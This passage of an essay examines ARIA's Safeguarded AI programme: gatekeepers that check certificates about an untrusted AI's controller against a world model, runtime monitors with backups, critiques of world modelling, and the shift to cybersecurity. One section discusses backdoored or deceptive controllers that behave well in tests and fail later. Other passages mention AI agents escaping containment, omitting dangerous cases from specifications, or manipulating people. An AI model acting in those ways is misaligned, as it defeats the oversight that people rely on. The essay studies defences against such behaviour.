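The scale for verifiers is the longest, with eleven levels. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, from a few improvised trials to using tools to examine the AI's internal states and find inputs that make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, the tests would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much they have covered so far. Level 9 gives a sound bound, so the true probability of failure, according to the model, is never higher than the stated one. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check.

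Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier of level 8 or above. In its 2024 programme thesis, ARIA aimed for world models of levels 2 to 4 and verifiers of levels 7 to 9, so it was willing to accept slightly weaker verification. The difference matters because running a level 7 verifier for a month without finding a failure doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

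ARIA called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper and gave balancing electricity grids as one possible use. For example, an AI could control a large battery that charges and discharges to keep a grid's frequency close to 50 hertz.

Engineers first write a model of the grid with the help of AI assistants. The model describes how supply and demand affect the frequency, how much demand can change in a minute, and how often power stations fail without warning. The engineers audit every part of the model because the later steps depend on it. The people affected then agree on a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout in the next hour. In ARIA's example, an injury counts only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. By the same rule, a blackout would not count against the battery's controller if it would have happened with the battery idle.

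A powerful but untrusted AI then trains a controller and searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification. ARIA, in a description of its funded projects, calls a certificate an efficiently checkable argument about a controller, a world model and a specification. A small program checks the certificate. ARIA wanted this program to be simple enough for people to formally verify too, because an AI that can try thousands of times may eventually find any bug in it. If the certificate fails, the checker can return a counterexample, such as a windy evening when two power stations stop at once, which the AI can use to train a better controller.

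A controller that passes the check can operate for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe state unless someone verifies it again. The time limit makes a proof easier to find, because the proof might only have to cover an hour instead of a century. Sometimes even an hour involves too many situations to check in advance, so ARIA's answer was to include a fast verifier in the running system to check decisions as they came up.

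While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model, especially the assumptions the proof relies on. If the model assumes that demand rises by at most 2 per cent in a minute and the monitor records a rise of 4 per cent, the certificate no longer applies, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

The monitor then hands control to a backup. Switching the AI off may not be safe, since a self-driving car whose controller stops at speed will crash. The backup relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so its certificate covers more situations, but it performs less well. A car's backup might only slow down and pull over, and the battery's might respond to frequency with a fixed rule that engineers have used for years. The switch has to happen in time, and the monitor can react only to departures that show up in its data.

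### A certificate worked through

A very small model of the grid, with invented figures, can show how a certificate works. The grid is in one of three states: normal, warning or failed. At each step, a normal grid moves to warning with a probability of at most 0.01 and otherwise stays normal. A grid in the warning state fails with a probability of at most 0.1 and otherwise returns to normal. A failed grid stays failed. The specification requires that a grid starting in the normal state have at most a 1 per cent chance of failing within 10 steps.

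The AI offers a danger score V as its certificate. V is 0 for the normal state, 0.1 for warning and 1 for failed. For each state, the checker calculates how much the score can rise on average in one step.

| State now | V now | Average V after one step, at most | Largest average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

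V rises by at most 0.001 per step on average, whatever state the grid is in. It starts at 0, so after 10 steps its average is at most 0.01. V is 1 when the grid has failed and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability that the grid has failed. That probability is therefore at most 1 per cent, and the specification holds.

If both probabilities stay at their limits, the actual chance of failure is about 0.89 per cent. The bound is slightly higher, mainly because V counts ending step 10 in the warning state as a tenth of a failure. The same three lines of arithmetic also prove the bound for every grid whose probabilities stay below the limits, even if they change from step to step or an enemy chooses them.

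A dishonest AI gains little by offering a bad score. If it gives the warning state a value of 0.5, the largest average rise becomes 0.005 and the bound becomes 5 per cent, which is true but too weak to meet the specification. If it claims a smaller rise than the real one, the checker finds the error when it calculates the rise itself.

The bound grows with time. After 1,000 steps it reaches 100 per cent and is uninformative, while the exact worst case is about 63 per cent. Dividing the 1,000 steps into a hundred periods of 10 helps because people can check the model between periods and stop if it no longer fits. The division by itself would not reduce the risk.

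### Why checking is easier than finding

To check V, the program needs only one small calculation for each state, using the states the grid can reach in a single step, so it never has to trace a whole history. To find V, someone has to choose values for all the states that make every one of these calculations come out right at once. That is easy with three states, and standard software could do it for thousands. It becomes hard when the state is a long list of continuous quantities, such as the voltage at every point of a network, because there are then infinitely many states.

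The same gap between searching and checking exists for proofs in general. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10 to the power of 50 possible strings of 50 symbols, but a checker reads only the one it receives. *Provably safe systems* mentions a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that takes about 300 lines of code and works for almost any area of mathematics. The search can be arbitrarily complex and opaque, because a mistake in it wastes time but doesn't make an invalid proof valid.

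Researchers have already used certificates of this kind with neural networks. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained one network to control a system and another to calculate its danger score. The score is never negative, is at most 1 where the system starts, and is at least some larger number, say 100, wherever the system is unsafe. Until the system reaches its target, the score must fall by at least a fixed amount per step on average. Since the average never rises above 1, the chance of the score ever reaching 100, and so of the system becoming unsafe, is at most 1 in 100. The system also cannot wander indefinitely, because the score would eventually fall below zero. It therefore reaches its target safely with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and unlike the bound for the grid, this one has no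 time limit.

The method can check infinitely many states with finitely many calculations because it assumes that a small change in the state makes only a limited difference to what happens next. If the score falls by a large enough margin at one point, it also falls at every point close enough to it.

Longer tasks are harder to certify because the risks of the separate stages add up. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) divides a task into stages, trains a certified controller for each, and proves a tighter bound so that combining the controllers weakens the guarantee less. The researchers tested this method on a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances, and the 2022 method on three simulated control tasks. These are small problems, and the method needs the system's equations in advance.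 The results show that a neural network can come with a certificate, but not that anyone could find one for a national grid.

### An answer to the complaint about testing

Pessimists complain that an AI may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a controller that works perfectly until 1 January 2030 and then causes a blackout. Tests in 2029 will show nothing unusual unless somebody changes the clock. If the model includes the date, a certificate has to cover every date, and no valid one exists for this controller because the danger score would have to jump when 2030 arrives.

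It makes no difference whether the controller behaves this way because it learned the wrong goal, is deliberately deceiving its developers, or contains a planted backdoor. Asked about such failures in 2022, davidad replied that the bad behaviour is what matters, and that checking against a model could rule it out, relative to the formal specification, whatever the cause. Some backdoors are so well hidden that no practical search can find the trigger. A verifier might not find it either, but it also could not certify the controller, so a gatekeeper that requires a proof would never let the controller run. A developer who relied on tests would release the same controller if nobody had found a fault.

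ARIA made the same comparison with today's evaluations, which test a model on a finite list of questions. Users can ask other questions, or build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly in ways no evaluator has tried. ARIA wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite family of starting conditions, so that nobody had to guess which ones to test. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try leads to a similar demand.

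Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check the plans of a system much smarter than they are. With a gatekeeper they wouldn't have to follow the plan. They would have to understand the world model and the specification, and a program would check whether the plan fits them. (Whether a clever AI could still cause harm through its choice among several valid plans is a separate question.)

Advocates cannot promise that the world model is right, but they do not think any other method avoids this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Someone who trusts a test, for example, assumes that the future will resemble the test, often without writing that assumption down. If a model states that demand never rises by more than 2 per cent in a minute, a regulator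 can dispute the claim and a monitor can check whether it holds. The history of cryptography gives some support to the case for explicit assumptions, since Rivest soon found the gap in Rabin's formal definition of security.

If developers adopted the method, people would still have to trust the world model, the specification, the checker, the hardware it runs on and the monitor's data, but not the AI. The pessimists think the AI's goals are the part of the problem that nobody knows how to solve.

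## What ARIA has funded and how its aim changed

When ARIA published Dalrymple's first thesis for Safeguarded AI in February 2024, a gatekeeper for powerful AI existed only in theory. ARIA set aside £59 million to build a prototype and show that it was worth using. It has since dropped its plan to train a certified AI system, cancelled the larger industry trials, and put more than a third of the budget into securing software and hardware against attack.

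### The plan of 2024

ARIA wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, clinical trials or mobile networks. An AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee would have to outperform existing methods and cope better with shocks. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds.

The work had three Technical Areas, and ARIA aimed each of them at something sceptics say:

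- Sceptics say nobody can specify formally what safety means in the real world. Scaffolding (TA1 in the 2024 numbering) was to produce a language in which engineers or epidemiologists could describe their own systems, and a checker for proofs about them. The descriptions had to fit together, because a lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity.
- Sceptics say that a provably safe AI would cost too much to compete. Under machine learning (the old TA2), one institution would train a controller with verified safety bounds and show, in simulation, that it did better than uncertified rivals.
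- Sceptics say that nobody would use such a system even if it existed. Applications (the old TA3) would persuade some organisation to run one in its daily operations.

ARIA planned to publish the scaffolding openly, so that rival companies and governments could check certificates from each other's AI systems. It wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification also works for a harmful one. It therefore asked for strict non-disclosure agreements and protection against leaks.

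ARIA's highest hope was that a successful demonstration would lead to a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could feasibly use frontier AI only inside systems with guarantees until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. Scientists would also have to agree that this period would last less than 15 years and that AI used this way would yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in that time.

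An appendix to the thesis explains the reasoning with a game between two developers, who each choose a safe design or a mainstream one. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. Mainstream AI causes an accident half the time, and a safe design does so 0.6 per cent of the time. If only one developer chooses safety, it wins the race only 5 per cent of the time, and it gets a tenth of the winner's value if it loses. For ten years, a safe design also earns about 17 per cent of what unconstrained AI would. These assumptions give each developer the following average results.

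| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by copying the other. If both expect safety, a developer that defects gets 0.51 instead of 0.66. Neither gains by being careful alone when both expect a race. ARIA hoped that good evidence would move everyone from expecting a race to expecting safety.

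The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent chance of an accident, which ARIA chose as the least confident value, not as an estimate. With the other figures unchanged, and whatever the rival does, a developer who puts the risk below about 34 per cent does better with mainstream AI, and one who puts it above about 93 per cent does better with the safe design. Developers who shared Yudkowsky's view of mainstream AI would therefore need no consensus to choose the safe design, provided they also believed the 0.6 per cent figure for it. Most developers are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and ARIA would have had to change their minds about the danger as well as about gatekeepers.

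### Who received the money

The table lists the parts of the programme. The information comes from ARIA's lists, except for the £14.2 million figure, which comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's notice to applicants, *ARIA*.

| Part of the programme | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1) | 22 projects | Some had finished by August 2026 |
| Software and user interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3) | £14.2 million offered to three to six teams | Continues, with a wider scope |
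| Social and legal questions (TA1.4) | Six teams | Remains part of TA1 |
| Machine learning (old TA2) | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled in November 2025, money moved to tooling |
| Application pilots (old TA3, Phase 1) | Nine teams | ARIA let them run to their planned end |
| Larger cyber-physical applications (old TA3, Phase 2) | A planned call | Cancelled early in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (TA2 since May 2026) | £22 million for eight projects | Under way |

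Most of the theory grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists who study how to describe systems precisely. Several work in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. On ARIA's list, David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK has a project on joining models of separate systems into a larger one, and Pawel Sobocinski in Tallinn works on diagrams that serve as a language for probability. Sam Staton at Oxford and Alexandra Silva at University College London study programs that make random choices. Others come from verification and control theory. Alessandro Abate at Oxford works on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on extending danger scores, like the one for the small electricity grid, to more complicated specifications. The grant recipients also include a philosopher, David Corfield.

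The grants were modest by the standards of AI research. Staton's project, for example, received £682,000 from ARIA, according to the University of Oxford. ARIA asked all 22 teams to produce a single joint result, a definition of the programme's languages about as long as a dissertation. It planned to judge the teams largely by how much they built on one another's work. By August 2026 ARIA had marked some projects as closed, including Ohad Kammar's project in Edinburgh on a core representation for the whole programme. Abate's project was still active.

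The clearest link to the pessimists' own research is a grant to Vanessa Kosoy of the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), co-inventor of infra-Bayesianism, for a project called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". In its first thesis, ARIA also asked theorists whether her work could be unified with that of computer scientists studying programs that mix chance with unknown choices. Those computer scientists had arrived at almost the same mathematical object as Kosoy and Appel, who were thinking only about AI safety. This overlap was a small part of ARIA's list, which is mostly about modelling languages and verification.

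ARIA says the six teams on social and legal questions come from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. Somebody has to choose the number in a specification such as "at most a 1 per cent chance of a blackout", and people who bear the risk may want a different number from those who profit. ARIA first put this work under machine learning, as a check that every new system would have to pass before release. It had moved the work to TA1 by the time it cancelled the machine-learning area, so the work continued.

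ARIA chose nine application teams for the pilots, two of them led by Oxford researchers (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). The teams were to find out what users needed and draft models by hand, and ARIA would then pick two to four fields for full-scale work. One pilot, SAILS, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who run pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems. This is useful groundwork, but still several steps short of an AI that manages a supply chain under a certificate.

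### The pivot

The £18 million for machine learning was the largest single award in the original plan. Up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and the winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple stopped the competition shortly before the deadline.

He gave his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same. He now thought commercial developers would soon produce many of the abilities the programme was meant to fund. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once. ARIA's chief executive agreed during a call.

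The argument is strong for some of the cancelled work, because AI companies want models that are good at mathematics and programming, and such models will also be better at finding proofs and drafting formal descriptions. It is weaker for the part of the project meant to train controllers that a verifier could certify. Companies have less reason to develop those on their own, since few of their customers ask for certificates.

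ARIA moved the £18 million into developing tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's favourite example was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once sent their signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

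He also expected AI companies to train new models on the toolkit, which ARIA would give away. A proof checker gives a better training signal than a set of tests, because a program can pass tests by cheating but has to be correct in every case to satisfy the checker. Dalrymple called this "a win-win", because models trained this way would then make the tools more useful. Pessimists who want frontier development to stop would probably see a public safety programme helping companies to make their models more capable. Giving the toolkit away for this use was a striking change from ARIA's 2024 plan to keep its own machine-learning methods closely guarded.

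Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications. It had wanted to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a gatekeeper, at much lower risk than through a general-purpose chat service. Such a demonstration made most sense if developers might hold back their most dangerous systems. ARIA concluded that they had not, and that events had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper on a grid controller cannot stop someone from attacking the grid with the same underlying model and no gatekeeper.

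ARIA, like MIRI before it, changed course because AI was moving quickly. MIRI had given up its theoretical work, but ARIA kept its theory teams on their existing contracts and dropped the part of its plan that would have produced a certified AI.

Soon afterwards, Ammann took over Safeguarded AI from Dalrymple, who had been a director for almost three years. ARIA announced the change in *Term-limited by design* on 30 April 2026. ARIA's directors normally serve three years, with a possible extension of two, so the timing was not unusual. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began.

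### Eight projects on cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026, ARIA published Ammann's first large call for proposals, which offered £20 million for software whose main security properties come with machine-checked proofs. ARIA had a precedent in HACMS, a programme that Kathleen Fisher led at DARPA, the American defence research agency, before she became ARIA's chief executive. HACMS researchers put verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard, and professional attackers failed to break in.

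Such proofs were slow and expensive to produce. The team that verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, needed about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay making ARIA's case for the call, asks whether the methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K fix.

The call organises the work into eight-week cycles. A team of typically two to four people spends six weeks building and verifying a component. A separate group of attackers, who can watch the whole process, then spends a week trying to break it. In the eighth week the builders study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, and all the work has to end by late November 2027.

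The proof that the software is secure already covers every input that the model allows, so the attackers look for what the specification left out, or for an assumption that is false on a real machine, much as Rivest did with Rabin's encryption system. This job differs from the red-teaming that ARIA criticised in its first thesis for giving very little assurance. ARIA admits that a specification may be incomplete and that its trusted parts may fail in use.

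The call is also limited to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a machine. It excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. On that estimate, even complete success would leave 60 to 70 per cent of the cost, and attackers who could no longer break the software would presumably put more effort into tricking its users.

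ARIA had expected to choose three to six teams of builders. It announced eight projects with £22 million in total and kept the call open for more. According to ARIA, they range from protecting the code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. The containment work comes closest to the pessimists' concerns, since an AI trying to escape the computer it runs on may look for the kind of flaw that a proof can rule out. The Android work is less specific to those concerns, because phones would need better security even if AI posed no danger of its own.

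### The thesis of May 2026

In the same month as the call, ARIA replaced Dalrymple's thesis with one by Ammann, and the programme will now try to make society more resilient. The stated reasons for the change are that AI is progressing quickly and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can check it, and Ammann wants ARIA's open toolkit to close that gap.

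The 2024 plan already included resilience as a way to reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level. ARIA claimed then that success in all three areas would reveal a "viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". The 2026 thesis contains no comparable claim. The promised results are secure infrastructure and AI that organisations can use responsibly where mistakes have serious consequences. Some of the old ambition remains in weaker form, since Ammann hopes that working examples will change what engineers, regulators and safety researchers believe is possible.

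Much of the technical plan remains too. The tools still have to handle world models, specifications and certificates, and uncertainty that a single probability can't express. ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later uses, and describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But cybersecurity comes first, the programme ends in December 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another funding call in 2027. It expects others to build the most important applications after its funding ends.

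ARIA's website now reflects the change. The thesis of May 2026 still placed Safeguarded AI in "Mathematics for Safe AI", one of the broad "opportunity spaces" into which ARIA groups its programmes. The programme's page now places it in "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Under the same heading, ARIA invites proposals for software agents that can negotiate securely and for research that turns empirical security into provable guarantees. The new label is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the way ARIA now spends its money.

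For a pessimist, the most important open question in ARIA's new thesis is whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that found it. But ARIA also wants AI agents to help write the models and specifications, and it accepts that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. If an agent leaves a dangerous case out of a specification, the proof checker will still correctly confirm that the software meets that specification.

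The 2024 plan allowed only AI of roughly human ability to help write models and specifications, and required people to review every change. The AI that searched for proofs and controllers could be strongly superhuman. Ammann's thesis sets no such limit on ability. It relies on better tools to help a small human team audit the work of a much larger number of agents, and on monitoring whether alignment methods continue to work as AI improves.

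That may be sensible for a programme with about a year and a half left to run. If models do stay steerable until 2030, the tools could secure a great deal of software in the meantime. But the pessimists expect alignment methods that work on today's models to fail on much more capable ones. They want to know how anyone would steer those models, and ARIA's new plan depends on someone else working that out.

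## Can the world be modelled and the proofs be found?

A gatekeeper can work only if people can write a model that includes everything decisive and somebody can then find a proof about that model. AI has become much better at finding proofs since ARIA started Safeguarded AI in 2024, at least in mathematics and software. Models of the physical world have improved far less, and the programme's critics think modelling is the harder part.

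### A valid proof about the wrong grid

In the three-state model of an electricity grid, a normal grid moved to the warning state with a probability of at most 0.01 per step, and a certificate proved that the grid had at most a 1 per cent chance of failing within 10 steps. If the true probability is 0.05, perhaps because the engineers took their measurements during a mild winter, the chance of failure within 10 steps is about 4.2 per cent. The proof contains no error and a checker would still accept it, but it relies on a probability that is wrong for the real grid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time.

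The engineers can respond by loosening the model to allow any probability up to 0.05. The danger score can now rise by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, so the bound after 10 steps is 5 per cent. That bound holds for the real grid, but it no longer meets the specification of 1 per cent, so the gatekeeper would reject the controller. The looser model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it includes everything the real system might do. To write one, the engineers need only a limit that the true probability never exceeds.

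Every such margin loosens the bound. If the engineers also double the limit on the probability that a grid in the warning state fails, to 0.2, the bound rises to 10 per cent. Margins multiply when a disaster requires several things to go wrong in a row, so ten events with a safety factor of two each would loosen the bound about a thousandfold. If the engineers set no limit on the probability that a normal grid moves to warning, no certificate can establish a bound below about 41 per cent.

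A monitor might catch the original mistake. In 100 steps starting from the normal state, a grid that obeys the first model has at most about a 2 per cent chance of producing four or more warnings, while the real grid has a little over a 50 per cent chance. Engineers who collected this data before switching the controller on would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. If they relied on a monitor that collected the data afterwards, they might learn too late, since the real grid has more than a one in three chance of failing during those 100 steps. Neither approach would detect a danger that gives no warnings, because there would be no data to collect.

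### Engineers who doubt the models

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have written the fullest critiques of world models. Both argue as engineers rather than pessimists. They like formal verification as a way of improving software, but think its advocates promise far too much about the physical world.

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. The tool did not model the descent or a short circuit in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions, about half of which have failed. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

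He also points out that nobody has proved that a drone will not crash or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so he takes their absence as a sign that they are impractical. This is reasonable evidence that they have been impractical so far, but weaker evidence that they will remain so, because until recently proofs were too expensive for most software as well.

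Dickson thinks the gravest AI threats are also the hardest to model. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, which suggests that a map of the whole brain would take up more than a billion terabytes.

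These figures are less damaging than they look, because a guarantee can set a limit without predicting an exact value. Forecasters cannot predict the exact temperature in London at noon a year from today, but they can be sure it will be below 60°C. Dickson's figures do not rule out a limit for viruses that is both true and useful.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, an open-source tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break them, which he says about a million developers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk at an event run by the research organisation FAR.AI, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed the threats that concern them and asked why each would or would not be a problem. He thinks that building a machine able to prove the DNA it makes is safe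 for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

He also says that nobody can verify the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Nora Ammann largely agreed in a reply to critics, before she took over Safeguarded AI. But ARIA's plan never depended on verifying those numbers, since a gatekeeper checks the network's outputs.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier, and experts can at least read and dispute a written model. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint in reply to Ammann is harder to dismiss. He wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guaranteed-safe AI is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He called the agenda vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project prove him wrong. ARIA planned one in its first thesis but has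 since cancelled most of the work towards it.

Safety engineers at the University of York have a related worry about models that AI systems learn from data. These models are good at predicting what will probably happen next, but engineers also need to know what could happen when a sensor degrades or an assumption fails. Developers do not usually design learned models to represent these possibilities explicitly. A model that predicts demand correctly on 364 days of the year has an excellent average score, but a certificate based on it is useless if the model fails on the day of a storm.

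### A model that has to include its user

Agent foundations researchers, many of them pessimists, have a different objection, which is that an AI is part of the world it has to model. MIRI's 2014 agenda listed realistic world-models as an unsolved problem for this reason. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2 to the power of *n* states. The world includes that computer and everything else, so it has more states, and the computer cannot hold a different description of each. Adding memory does not help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

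Besides lacking space, a computer may be unable to predict correctly when its forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose two power stations are each about to run out of fuel, and there is enough spare fuel for one. A computer forecasts which station will run short and sends the fuel there. The station it names gets the fuel, and the other runs short. Every forecast it can make is therefore false, even though the rules are simple and the computer has all of them. An outside observer who never acted on a forecast could easily predict the result.

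A gatekeeper for a battery can avoid most of this. Its model need not describe every state of the world, because an over-approximation treats many states as one. The designers can also leave the AI's reasoning out of the model and assume it might take any action its equipment permits, such as charging or discharging at any rate up to the maximum. The method becomes less secure if the AI also helps to write the model or influences the people who maintain it, because it can then affect the world in ways the model leaves out.

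The agent-foundations objection is weak against a narrow gatekeeper but much stronger against a universal one. MIRI's researchers wanted to know how a powerful agent should reason about a world that contains it, and a good model of the British electricity grid would not help them answer that.

### When a loose model is still worth having

Some loosening is already routine in engineering. Omohundro points to software that computes provable bounds on the solution of an equation, instead of a single rounded number. For example, if a quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square must lie between 3.61 and 4.41. These bounds account for errors in the calculation, but not for a wrong equation. Omohundro thinks the accuracy a model needs for safety depends on how strong the adversary is.

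Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was how the bat's soft rubber behaves when it hits the ball. The researchers represented it with three extra springs. Ammann says this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but she admits that nobody had certified how large the error could be. A safety guarantee needs a proven limit on the error or a backup that can take over in time.

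Her most ambitious example is an answer to Dickson's simulated body. She argues that to guarantee a virus will not infect a person, it is enough to show that it cannot get into a human cell, which does not require simulating an immune system. A computer would take each pairing of a protein that the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surface, that would make 90,000 small calculations.

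The test would also reject some useful things, such as gene therapies that must enter cells to work. Ammann proposes that scientists stockpile antibodies against each dangerous protein, and that DNA synthesisers refuse to make fragments for which no antibody can exist. She says all this is too hard at present.

The test's soundness depends on specific claims about biology. Two viral proteins that open a cell only when they work together would pass a check of single pairs. Dickson mentions that a sequence could also do harm without getting into a human cell by itself, if somebody inserted it directly with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The model of each interaction would also need a proven limit on its error. But biologists can examine such claims one by one and add further checks, which is a far smaller job than Dickson had in mind.

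Omohundro's simpler answer is to have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and to use a synthesiser that can make nothing else. Engineers would then have to prove only that nobody can bypass this restriction, while the board would decide which sequences are safe. In their 2023 paper, he and Tegmark had asked for more, a proof that new molecular designs are safe for humans. Omohundro compares the list of sequences to the way chip designers restrict themselves to layouts that they know will behave as intended. In both cases people simplify the world until a model fits it. They lose some freedom by doing so, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it.

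Human psychology is much harder to model. One critic asked Ammann to sketch a sound over-approximation of it. The model of a warehouse can allow a worker to move in any direction as fast as the quickest sprinter, because human bodies have a top speed. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a cleverly written message can make its reader do. A model that allowed any reader to do anything after any message would cover every real reaction, but it would also allow any message to lead to catastrophe, so the only AI that could pass the check would be one that never sends messages. A model that assumes readers will resist certain kinds of manipulation could certify more, but its guarantee would depend on an assumption that a superhuman AI might be able to break.

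Ammann concedes most of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, or any problem that depends on what particular individuals do. Large groups can be easier to model. If the electricity demands of a million households vary independently, each typically by 50 per cent of its average, their total typically varies by only about 0.05 per cent. But an AI that could send all of them the same message might break that independence by getting them to switch on their ovens at once.

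Loosening a model works best where harm must pass through a few channels with known limits and the owner can tolerate some false alarms. Battery controllers fit this description fairly well, and DNA synthesisers might, but conversation with a superhuman AI does not. Ammann herself lists manipulation of people among the reasons such an AI would be unsafe to deal with directly, so the guarantee is weakest in one of the cases where people would most want it.

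### ARIA's common language

Someone also has to write these models. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains Dalrymple's original proposal, describes how language models close to human ability would gradually work all human knowledge into one model with many levels of detail. ARIA now aims to develop a common language in which people and AI agents can write separate models and then join them.

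Scientists already have many modelling languages, including differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for random change. ARIA argues that choosing any one of them would limit what the tools can be used for. It is relying on category theory to find a framework that can express them all, because circuits, state machines and many other models are diagrams in which parts connect according to rules. ARIA compares its highest ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis for SQL, the standard database language.

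One of the modelling languages is a type of Petri net. An ordinary Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move the tokens from place to place. For example, a token might be a crate of food and a transition might be its delivery. The diagram shows what can happen and in what order, but not how long it takes or how likely it is. In a notebook post from September, ARIA (2026) describes an extended version in which each token carries data, such as an expiry date, and each transition happens after a random delay. Some of the data can change continuously, as when food loses freshness. A modeller can state that only crates with more than a year of shelf life may leave the warehouse, or that an old van is more likely to break down if it has missed its maintenance. ARIA applies this version to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a factory that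 makes computer chips.

The language also has to represent what modellers don't know. Suppose they know that a normal grid moves to warning with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. If they treat the two ends as equally likely and ignore the values between them, the average chance of failure within 10 steps is about 2.6 per cent. This is the Bayesian approach, which puts a probability on each possibility. Under Knightian uncertainty, they would give no weights and report the worst case, which is 4.2 per cent. An insurer with hundreds of grids might prefer the average, if the weights are right. The worst case is more useful against an opponent who can choose the conditions. ARIA wants a framework that can represent both kinds of uncertainty. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), which lists ARIA's grants in this area, mentions possible links between one team's formalism and imprecise probability,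 a branch of mathematics that uses sets of probabilities in this way.

### Joining certificates together

Combining models makes them much harder to check. If ten connected machines have 1,000 states each, together they have 10^30 joint states, far too many to examine. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) shows how to combine certificates for the parts into one for the whole. ARIA funded the work.

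They describe each machine by its states, an update rule *u* and an output rule *v*. If the machine is in state *s* and receives input *i*, its next state is *u*(*s*, *i*), and its output is *v*(*s*). An engineer chooses a set φ of safe states, an assumption α about the inputs and a guarantee γ about the outputs. The machine is certified if two statements hold for every *s* and *i*:

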